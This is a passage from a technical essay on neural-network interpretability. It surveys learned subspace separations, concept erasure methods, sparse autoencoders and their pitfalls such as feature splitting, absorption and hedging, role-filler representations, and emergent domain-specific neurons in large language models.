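The smaller intended drop is 31.4 percentage points and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index calculated from these averages is about 0.28. Fifteen dimensions per block were enough to reach this value. Neither permutations nor rotations produced an index much above zero at any block size tested. Motion and colour therefore had separable subspaces, though these were apparently not at right angles to each other.

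The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, because both decisions also depend on the residual. A function can have a part of its own and still depend on parts it shares with other functions.

The same networks show that information can be present but not needed. Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and did the same for colour. The two directions explained 77% and 76% of the variation, but deleting either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

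### Could a flexible map create the separation?

A search over all invertible matrices is so flexible that Q might impose a division the network doesn't have. To check for this, Saha and colleagues paired the comparison task with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with another that adds a cue about which stimuli to ignore. The tasks in each pair share most of their computation, and the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In a test on the motion and colour networks, learned maps scored 0.261 on average, random maps with exactly the same stretches scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.

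These controls make it very unlikely that flexibility alone produces a double dissociation. But they don't show that each function is located in the block named after it, because a skewed map can connect directions that the network keeps apart. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that separately represents the subject's gender and whether the next verb should be singular or plural.

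Let g be −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. Let v be negative for a singular verb and positive for a plural verb. The model never uses g to choose between "is" and "are". We can nevertheless define new coordinates

p = g

q = v − 2g,

which means that v = q + 2p. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and v = −1, so p = −1 and q = 1. If we replace p with the value from a sentence about a woman, p = 1, then v becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the model switches to a plural verb. It now looks as if the model uses gender to choose the verb.

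Deletion can mislead in the same way. Setting p to zero changes v from −1 to 1, so the model again chooses the wrong verb, although p contains only gender. This can't happen with a rotation, because deleting a block at right angles to the others changes only directions within that block. The rotation result for the tanh network is therefore easier to interpret than the linear one, even though its index is lower. The linear results still show that one can disable either function while mostly sparing the other, but they are weaker evidence about where the network stores the information.

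Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can create such a false connection under fairly mild conditions, and that a rotation can do the same in swapping experiments under stricter conditions. They found a probable case in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers correctly 99.1% of the time. By swapping one learned coordinate, they could change the tens digit as if they had changed whether the model carried a one. But when they deleted the two-dimensional subspace containing this coordinate, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the simpler explanation is that normal addition doesn't rely on the subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had described a related illusion in which an intervention activates a normally dormant pathway.

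The size of a learned effect can also be misleading. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied experiments that copy part of a model's state from one input to another. Copying a learned part often changed the output more than copying the entire state, which is possible because the rest of the state can shift the output in the opposite direction. Most of the excess disappeared when they kept the method but stopped optimizing it for larger effects. Saha and colleagues measured their indices on held-out trials, but during training they kept whichever version of Q scored best on an approximate measure of dissociation, so I would not read much into the difference between 0.37 and 0.47.

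Nonlinear maps would make these problems much worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that researchers can match any network to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map.

### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For pretrained image and language models, which don't come with two clearly defined tasks, Saha and colleagues trained Q on the minimal pairs described in the first section. For images, training brings pictures of the same scene close together in the content block and pictures in the same style close together in the style block. It pushes other pictures apart.

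The test set had 100 scenes in 100 styles, so each picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. The style ratio compares how many of a picture's 99 nearest neighbours share its style in the style block and in the content block. The content ratio is the reverse comparison for content. A ratio of 1 means that neither block is better than the other. For Swin-Base, a transformer that processes images, the ratios were:

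| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other image models showed the same progression. The exceptions were ResNets, an older family of image networks, whose ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map. Training on shuffled labels left the Swin-Base ratios close to 1. An attempt to separate a digit picture's content from its category failed, as it should have, because anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit.

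For language, one block was for grammar and the other for meaning. The syntax score is 0 if both blocks are equally good at finding sentences with the same grammar, and 1 if the meaning block never finds any. The semantics score works the same way for paraphrases. When only the nearest neighbour was counted, a small language model called Pythia 410M scored 0.33 for syntax and 0.16 for semantics with a permutation, and 0.94 and 0.66 with a linear map. (The main text of the paper attributes these numbers to GPT-2 XL, but the appendix lists them under Pythia 410M and gives GPT-2 XL separate linear scores of 0.95 and 0.79.) Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so the "meaning" block may partly represent vocabulary. The syntax result is more impressive because sentences with the same grammar had almost no words in common.

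All of these results depend on retrieval, which only shows which property most influences distances within a block. Suppose a block has two coordinates, one equal to the style and the other equal to 0.01 times the content. Nearly all of a picture's nearest neighbours will match its style, yet a later layer could multiply the second coordinate by 100 and recover the content exactly. This is plausible because some of the learned maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. Saha and colleagues also didn't delete the blocks from these models and measure what the models could still do. They suggest this as a next step, for example by deleting the content block and testing whether a model can still judge textures but no longer recognises objects. The vision and language results therefore show that the information is separable, but don't yet show this for the functions.

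Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, found a more uneven separation between grammar and meaning in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter language model. They represented a sentence's grammar by the average activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, and its meaning by the average for its translations into six languages. They then removed one of these directions from the sentence's activations and measured how similar they remained to those of sentences with the same grammar or meaning. Removing the meaning direction had no significant effect on grammatical similarity, but removing the grammar direction caused a larger drop in similarity of meaning. These tests also measure similarity, not the model's behaviour. Because the directions differ from sentence to sentence, they don't form one fixed subspace for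 grammar and another for meaning.

### Deleting a subspace from the weights

So far, the deletions have acted on activations, but deleting a subspace is equivalent to changing the weights that read it. Suppose the next layer starts by computing Wh + c. Let P be the projector onto the subspace, the matrix that keeps the part of h inside the subspace and discards the rest. Deleting the subspace replaces h with (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix, so the next layer computes

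W(I − P)h + c.

We get the same result if we leave h alone and replace W with

W′ = W(I − P).

The projector for a block found with Q is P = Q⁻¹DQ, where D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the block's coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

In the two-neuron layer, every entry of the projector for concept a is 1/2. If a later neuron has the weights (3, 1), it receives

3(a + b)/√2 + (a − b)/√2 = (4a + 2b)/√2.

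The edited weights are (1, −1), which give

(a + b)/√2 − (a − b)/√2 = 2b/√2.

The edit removes a's contribution and preserves b's, although it changes both weights. In a larger network, the edit may change every weight in W, but the part it removes, WP = W − W′, has a rank no higher than the number of dimensions in the subspace. If W has 4,000 rows and 1,000 columns, deleting one direction can change all four million weights, but 5,000 numbers are enough to specify the change.

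A difference scattered over the weights can correspond exactly to the removal of one concept, as long as the concept has its own subspace. This bears directly on the 1990 argument, in which Ramsey and colleagues compared Networks A and B, saw scattered differences, and concluded that none of them corresponded to the added proposition.

The edit has to cover everything that takes h as input, which in the recurrent networks means the recurrent weights and the output weights. Each neuron also carries over a fixed fraction of its previous activation, but this needs no separate edit because deleting a subspace twice has the same effect as deleting it once. Editing the two weight matrices therefore reproduces the deletion at every time step, so the double dissociations in these networks are also results about weights.

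Transformers are more complicated. Many later layers read the residual stream. They usually rescale it first, so removing one part changes the scale of the others. Later layers can also recompute the concept from any remaining evidence.

### Is the whole concept in the subspace?

Concept erasure removes a concept from activations while keeping everything else. One method, INLP, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions it uses and repeats with a new classifier. A later method, LEACE, erases the concept in one step and changes the activations as little as possible. It guarantees that a linear classifier can learn nothing about the concept from the edited activations, a property that *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls linear guardedness. LEACE generally uses a skewed projector, so its edit also has the form W(I −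 P).

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for judging such a subspace. Two concern containment:

- Retention is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from the subspace alone.
- Leakage is how accurately a classifier can predict it after the subspace has gone.

The other two concern disentanglement from a second concept:

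- Purity is the error rate for the second concept when the classifier sees only the subspace. Higher is better.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept after the subspace has gone. Lower is better.

They applied these measures to BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. For gender, a subspace based on an ordinary linear classifier and the LEACE subspace both had a retention of 99.3%. But deleting the classifier's subspace left a leakage of 98.7%, so it removed almost none of the information about gender. Deleting the LEACE subspace reduced leakage to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. BERT's activations evidently carry the same information in several directions. So even when we can read a concept perfectly from one subspace, we may be able to read it from others too.

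The damage to other concepts also depends on which concept is erased. Deleting the LEACE subspace for gender raised the error rate for profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%, while deleting the one for profession raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. A subspace for 28 professions has many more dimensions than one for two genders, so it can overlap more with other concepts.

Some concepts may not fit into a small subspace. Naowarat and colleagues tried to separate speech sounds from speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model. Using LEACE, they found a fairly good subspace for the sounds. Deleting it reduced a classifier's accuracy in identifying the sounds from 87.8% to 29.6% and hardly affected speaker identification.

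A subspace for speakers was much harder to find when the test used new voices. Even when LEACE was fitted to 1,172 speakers, deleting a 40-dimensional subspace left a leakage of 39.7%. Enlarging the subspace to 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9%, but it then also contained a lot of information about sounds, and deleting it raised the error rate for sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Deleting 700 dimensions raised the error rate to 36.6%. LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it, and a voice outside that data can differ from the others in a new direction.

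The guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is 0 when a concept is absent and equally likely to be −1 or 1 when it is present. The average is zero in both cases, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way can't use the activation to detect the concept. A nonlinear classifier can still detect it from the activation's absolute value.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) removes some of this nonlinear information too. The method trains a nonlinear classifier and moves each set of activations so that the classifier becomes less confident. To avoid damaging other concepts, it moves them only in directions in which similar, natural activations vary. It repeats these steps, retraining the classifier from time to time. The strongest version, which starts with LEACE, outperformed earlier nonlinear methods while doing the same damage to other concepts. But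 each input gets its own edit, so replacing W with a single W(I − P) can't reproduce the result. If a concept can only be removed this way, it may still be separable in the activations, but it doesn't have a fixed linear subspace of its own.

### Differences between layers

How separate a concept looks also depends on the layer. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) draw a simple boundary around a concept's activations, using their direction and length, and test it on equal numbers of new examples with and without the concept. Their disentanglement score is the proportion of examples inside the boundary that have the concept, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

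In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the average score was 0.79 for concepts defined by particular words and 0.57 for broader categories of meaning that people had labelled. Scores generally fell towards the later layers, especially for the word-based concepts. In several image models, however, concepts became more separate towards the later layers.

Overlapping boundaries don't rule out separate subspaces. If we add the same long vector to all the activations in a layer, they point in nearly the same direction and have similar lengths, so the boundaries may overlap almost completely. But a linear readout can cancel the added vector with a constant and distinguish the concepts as well as before. This may be why Saha and colleagues could still separate grammar from meaning in every layer of GPT-2 XL that they tested, although they also studied different concepts in a different model.

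## Can overlapping activations be decoded into a list of separate features?

The searches in the previous section start from a concept that researchers have chosen and can label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels because it learns a long list of directions, usually called a dictionary, from the activations alone. Researchers tend to call the entries "features", but nobody knows in advance whether they match anything the network represents, so "items" is a safer word.

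### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two layers. Its input is a vector of activations, x, recorded from the model under study. The first layer, the encoder, calculates a strength for each item i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

There are often 32 times as many items as dimensions, but most of the strengths are zero on any one input. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by the item's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

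x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|

over a large collection of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second charges for every active item, and λ sets how much error the autoencoder will accept to save on items. The factor |dᵢ| prevents it from avoiding the charge with tiny strengths and very long directions.

The earlier example of a layer that represents French, chess and rain shows why the penalty helps. If the dictionary's three items are the layer's own directions, a text about chess needs one item at strength 1, for a penalty of 1. If the items lie along the neuron axes instead, the same text needs two items at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37. As long as topics rarely occur together, the dictionary that matches the layer has the lowest penalty.

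The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If an item of length 1 should have strength a, the autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. Barez and colleagues describe several newer designs that avoid this. One drops the penalty, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero.

### What Anthropic's dictionaries contained

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model. The resulting dictionaries included items for Arabic script and DNA sequences. It was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million items, and in each, fewer than 300 items were active on an average token.

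One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to errors in computer code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. Turning it up made the model report an error in correct code, and turning it down made the model predict the output of faulty code as if the fault weren't there. Using a third feature, for addition, the researchers made the model predict that a function multiplying 1 by 2 would return 3.

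These experiments show that the directions affect behaviour in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence that the items are separate parts, because the settings were far outside the normal range. For example, the researchers turned the code-error item down by holding it at minus five times its maximum, though an item's strength is never negative in normal use. Setting items to zero is closer to an ablation. In the prompt where John wants to be alone and the model must say how he feels, the two items that contributed most to choosing "sad" over "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The researchers didn't use this example to test whether unrelated abilities survived.

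The items at least did not simply duplicate individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82% of items had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

### Are the items easier for people to recognise?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons with dictionary items in two image networks, in experiments that recruited 481 people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or item and nine that didn't, then picked which of two new images belonged with the first group. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

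| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary items |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The matched experiments address a flaw in earlier studies. If all the contrasting images show monkeys, participants can pick the image without a monkey without working out what the neuron responds to. When Colin and colleagues chose contrasting images from similar categories, the advantage of dictionary items on ResNet50 grew.

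The dictionaries came from non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also writes activations as sums of parts, so the experiments don't test sparse autoencoders directly. Each dictionary also had only ten items, learned from the images that most activated one neuron. But the result agrees with older studies of word vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) mentions one in which people correctly judged which word didn't belong in a group 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with sparse ones.

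Recognisable items make a network easier to describe, but a person could recognise an item that the network never uses. Colin and colleagues partly checked for this by estimating how sensitive the networks' outputs were to each neuron and item. The items mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

### The strong feature hypothesis

These successes encouraged a bolder idea, sometimes called the strong feature hypothesis, that everything a network represents is a direction with a single meaning. If so, a long enough list of directions would describe the network completely. Barez and colleagues cite support for the claim that some concepts are best represented by directions, but not for the stronger claim that all are.

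Klindt and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that activations can be decoded into a list of features. They assume that a set of underlying variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generates the data. If a network's training task requires all of these variables, its activations must, under certain conditions, be a linear function of them. If only a few variables are active at once, sparse coding can then recover each one. As an illustration, they add an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball. The sum is close to the activations for a picture of both.

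The argument's weak point is that it assumes a fixed list of variables and a task that requires every one of them. Recovery also requires directions that don't overlap too much, and Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models.

Other critics doubt that everything a network has learned is represented by a state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recalled a chess program's designer criticising a rival program by saying that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and helped predict the rival's moves, but that goal did not appear in any line of its code. A search for a "queen out early" direction in such a system could fail because no such direction exists.

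### Items that split, absorb and merge

Even if a network does have its own list of features, a sparse autoencoder may not find it. One sign of this is feature splitting, in which one item in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. The smallest Claude dictionary had one item for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the 2023 work, an item for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into separate items for letters, for digits and for encoded text. Defenders can reply that a larger dictionary describes the same network in more detail. The new items point in similar directions to the old one, and a split can separate meanings that a smaller dictionary confused, such as investment banks and river banks. But this reply gives up the idea that one particular list is the network's own, because a description can have any level of detail.

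Feature absorption is harder to defend. Barez and colleagues give the example of an item for words that start with S, which fails to respond to "short" because a more specific item for that word responds instead. The penalty on active items encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have directions s and t, at right angles and of length 1, and the activations for the word are s + t. Using both items at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2. A single item with the direction (s + t)/√2 reconstructs the activations just as well at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Anyone who deleted the general item to remove "starts with S" would then miss "short", and would not discover this by checking the words that the item does respond to.

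A linear probe for "starts with S" can respond to "short" even when the autoencoder's "starts with S" feature does not. Defenders of separate features can therefore argue that the network still represents the general concept and the autoencoder has missed it. This is a good defence of separate features in the network, but it means that the autoencoder can fail to find them.

Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists as "feature hedging". Suppose a dictionary has room for only one item to cover both December and Christmas, whose directions are at right angles. Christmas never comes up without December, and half of the texts that mention December also mention Christmas. If the item switches on at strength 1 for December, we can give it the direction "December plus β times Christmas".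 Its squared error is then β² on December texts without Christmas and (1 − β)² on those with it, so the best β is 1/2. This halves the average error compared with using the December direction alone, but the reconstruction now contains the wrong amount of Christmas in every text that mentions December.

A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy for merged items, but it makes splitting more likely. Researchers also can't assume that every merged item is a mistake, because Prieto and colleagues found that networks themselves place words such as "December" and "Christmas" in overlapping directions.

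### Different dictionaries, different lists

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write that the network's own list of features would have to be unique and complete, with items that don't break down into smaller ones. They tested for completeness and indivisibility using eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items for one layer of GPT-2, and two dictionaries for a newer model.

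Researchers tested completeness by adding items from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction error fell when an item carried new information and rose when it repeated something the smaller dictionary already had, because the same contribution was then counted twice. The larger dictionaries had items of both kinds, so the smaller ones had missed some information altogether.

Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary to test whether its items break down further. An item for Einstein was roughly the sum of parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They explain this with coloured shapes, much like those in Olah's note. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary may have six items, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine items, one for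 each combination, so only one is active. The penalty for active items favours the larger dictionary, even though the network has only six features.

So a larger dictionary may include information that a smaller one lacks and still be further from the network's own code. Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger dictionaries is unlikely to produce one correct list. They don't rule out that such a list exists, and they still think sparse autoencoders may be useful if researchers choose a size to suit the task.

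The decoded list of features also isn't unique. According to Barez and colleagues, if researchers train the same autoencoder twice on the same data from different random starts, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear features tend to appear in both lists, while rare ones vary.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained. The model could name every London borough, but the researchers found items for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that were rare in the training text were the most likely to be missing. The researchers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working items. They also pointed out that a model can refer to something without a dedicated item by combining others, such as "large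 non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City. Some concepts may therefore never have an item of their own.

The missing part can matter a lot. Barez and colleagues describe a test of cross-layer transcoders, a related method that replaces some of a model's calculations with sparse ones. When an 18-layer model ran entirely on the replacements, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts. Adding the error back can restore an exact match on a given prompt, but part of the calculation then remains unexplained.

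Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 items. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, which allows exactly k active items, recovered 99.9%, so the activations contained enough information to identify nearly all the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, this design recovered 43% and the other three only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

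They then trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at random values, or held close to them. On standard tests, these scored about as well as ordinary autoencoders, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well the items could be explained and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's behaviour. This is a serious problem for the tests, but it doesn't show that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. The most lenient version let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.02, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise it to about 0.6. An autoencoder could therefore learn a good deal even with these supposedly random directions.

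### Circles and curves

A list of items that are either active or inactive also suits some concepts better than others. Leask and colleagues mention a group of dictionary items in GPT-2 that together trace a circle for the days of the week. An angle is the natural way to describe a position on that circle. If Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday is at about 51, and a network could move forward one day by rotating the activations by that amount.

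An autoencoder can list each day of the week as a separate feature, and the labels would be accurate. But the seven days share two dimensions, so none has a dimension to itself. If we delete the Monday direction, a later layer that reads along the Tuesday direction receives 61% of its original signal. A layer that reads along the Thursday or Friday direction, which are almost opposite Monday, receives 19%. We can delete the whole plane that the days share without affecting other features, as long as nothing else uses it. The day of the week is therefore encoded in a separate part of the network's activations, and Monday is a position within that part.

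Curved representations could also explain why splitting may never stop. If a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, a dictionary with ten evenly spaced items can approximate any time with the nearest item, with a squared error of up to 9.5%. With twenty items, the maximum falls to 2.4%. Every increase in dictionary size improves the reconstruction and splits the items again, so there is no correct number of items.

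### Structures with roles and fillers

If a network represented a sentence as the sum of its words' directions, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation, because a sum ignores word order. The network could avoid this with separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would then need a feature for every combination of word and position.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a more economical idea from cognitive science. Each word is a "filler" with its own vector f, and each position is a "role" with its own vector r. To combine them, one multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. The representation of the whole sentence is

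W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b,

where W is a matrix that stretches and rotates the result, and b is a constant. The two-neuron layer from the first section is the simplest case. Its two directions are the roles, and the amounts a and b are the fillers. In general, every number in the final vector depends on every filler, but it is still possible to work out which filler has which role.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of trained networks and then replaced the real activations with the equation's output. If the network still gave the right answers, the equation had captured the information the network needed. They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. When each role specified a letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks gave completely correct answers at least 97% of the time on average, for every task and type of network.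 A scheme that ignored order failed, as did some schemes with many more roles, so the success wasn't just a result of having more numbers to adjust.

They then tested GPT-OSS, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced its activations for the variable parts of the input in every layer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

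The structure also let McCoy and colleagues edit single elements precisely, by subtracting the vector for one filler-role pair and adding the vector for another. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits worked 98% of the time. They could also move "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", so the model answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

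McCoy and colleagues also tested whether each pair was a combination or an item of its own. They fitted the equation without certain pairs, for example without any list that had C in third place, and then tested it on those pairs. If "C in third place" had an unrelated vector of its own, the other examples would not reveal it. The equation predicted the omitted pairs much better than chance for almost all of the networks, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

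This is some of the best evidence so far against inferring from mixed neurons that a network lacks discrete parts. Each edit changed the whole vector but altered only one element of the input and usually left the rest alone. The 1990 argument allowed for a hidden code of this kind but put the burden of finding one on its critics. Like the Othello network's board, though, these structures are in the activations, not the weights.

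Another limit is that the researchers supplied the roles themselves, and a role scheme can succeed even if it is richer than the one the network uses. The tasks also followed fixed templates. In GPT-OSS, changing a word's role required editing the activations for many other words, whereas changing the word itself mostly didn't, so the structure is less localised than the words that fill it. McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate symbol systems, and that the imprecision may be useful for the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

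### Labels for observers and states of the network

As of late 2026, sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for exploring a model when researchers don't know what to look for, but few specialists would treat the dictionary an autoencoder learns as the network's own list of features. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present the dictionary as one approximate way to divide up the activations. They think supervised methods may be more reliable for a concept chosen in advance. They also recommend checking whether a dictionary item is necessary and sufficient for its concept, and whether it affects anything else.

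Even an item that passes these checks can be a label that doesn't correspond to a state the network uses. Suppose a layer represents blue and square at right angles, and a dictionary has an item for "blue square". With a suitable threshold, the item is active only for blue squares. Subtracting its contribution whenever it is active removes both properties from blue squares and leaves all other inputs unchanged. The removal looks clean even though the layer has no separate part for blue squares, because the encoder's threshold distinguishes them from blue circles.

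If we delete the item's direction on every input instead, a blue circle keeps only half of its blue reading and gets a reading of −1/2 for square. This shows that "blue square" is a combination, since deleting the direction for blue removes blue from every input and leaves the shapes intact. A later layer could still give "blue square" a state of its own, for example with a neuron that is active only when both properties are present. Researchers would have to check this by examining what the network calculates from the activations, because a list of items for a single layer can't show it.

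## Do separate parts form when nobody assigns them?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and learned rotations to look for separate parts in new coordinates. Training may also form sets of ordinary neurons that each serve one kind of task, even when nobody assigns them. These sets are visible without any change of coordinates.

Researchers have known of small examples for years. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 study by Han, Andreas and colleagues, lists several. Dobs and colleagues trained an image network to recognise both faces and objects, and it formed a separate subnetwork for each. Other groups found neurons in language models that specialise in number agreement or arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a method from brain imaging to locate neurons that language tasks depend on, but got mixed results when they extended it to reasoning.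 Most such studies cover only one or two skills, so they can't show whether a large model separates broad categories of skill.

### Four kinds of task in six models

Human brains use largely different networks for language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other people. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks from these four domains to see whether language models separate the domains in the same way. The tasks include predicting whether an object will float or sink and inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

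Each task consists of pairs of inputs that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used attribution patching, which gives each neuron a score:

score = (z − z′) × g

z is the neuron's activation on the original input, and z′ is its activation on the altered input. The gradient, g, is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much of that preference would disappear if the neuron's activation changed from z to z′. A neuron that responds to the difference between the inputs but doesn't affect the answer gets a score near zero.

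The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. A clustering program that used only the overlaps recovered the four domains fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

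They then ablated the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another. During the test, those neurons had the activations that the altered version of the second task would have produced. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The results varied a lot between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain (points) | Accuracy drop in other domains (points) |
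|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most separate domain. Ablating its neurons hardly affects reasoning, and ablating the neurons for reasoning tasks lowers scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Social reasoning is the least convincing case. Ablating the neurons for other domains lowers scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from ablating the social neurons, and neither comparison for this domain is statistically significant.

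The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks but about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If all four domains count equally, the average drop within a domain is 19 points.

### Could the prompts explain the pattern?

Physical tasks tend to mention objects and social tasks tend to mention people, so the overlaps might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this in two ways.

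First, the researchers repeated the analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It does well on the language tasks but almost always fails the others. Its neurons showed a much weaker division into domains, and most of that division disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. The datasets and the method therefore don't produce four domains by themselves. But GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both inputs in a pair, so it may have had no reasoning neurons for the method to find.

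Second, they measured how similar the tasks' prompts were, using four methods, and clustered the tasks by that similarity instead. The best method, SBERT, is a network that compares the meanings of sentences. It scored 0.39, against 0.78 for the neurons. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. This effect was much smaller after adjusting for SBERT (0.14) than for the other methods (0.38 to 0.47), so the meaning of the prompts probably explains some of the pattern.

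The four methods compared the prompts but not the answers. Han and colleagues scored neurons at the last position before the answer, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, so some of the overlap may come from a shared way of producing answers.

### How separate are the domains?

Even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, the 12.9% overlap within a domain means that two tasks share about 460, and the 3.0% overlap across domains means that they share about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 would share about two. A domain is therefore not a single block of neurons, and tasks from different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce.

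The division is also less clear when we count more neurons. The top 5% of neurons for each task overlapped by 14.1% between tasks in the same domain and 10.2% between tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 2.6%, so chance explains only a small part of the overlap. In one 32-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 points within domains and about 16.6 across them. The most important neurons for a domain are fairly specialised, but many of the less important ones are used in several domains.

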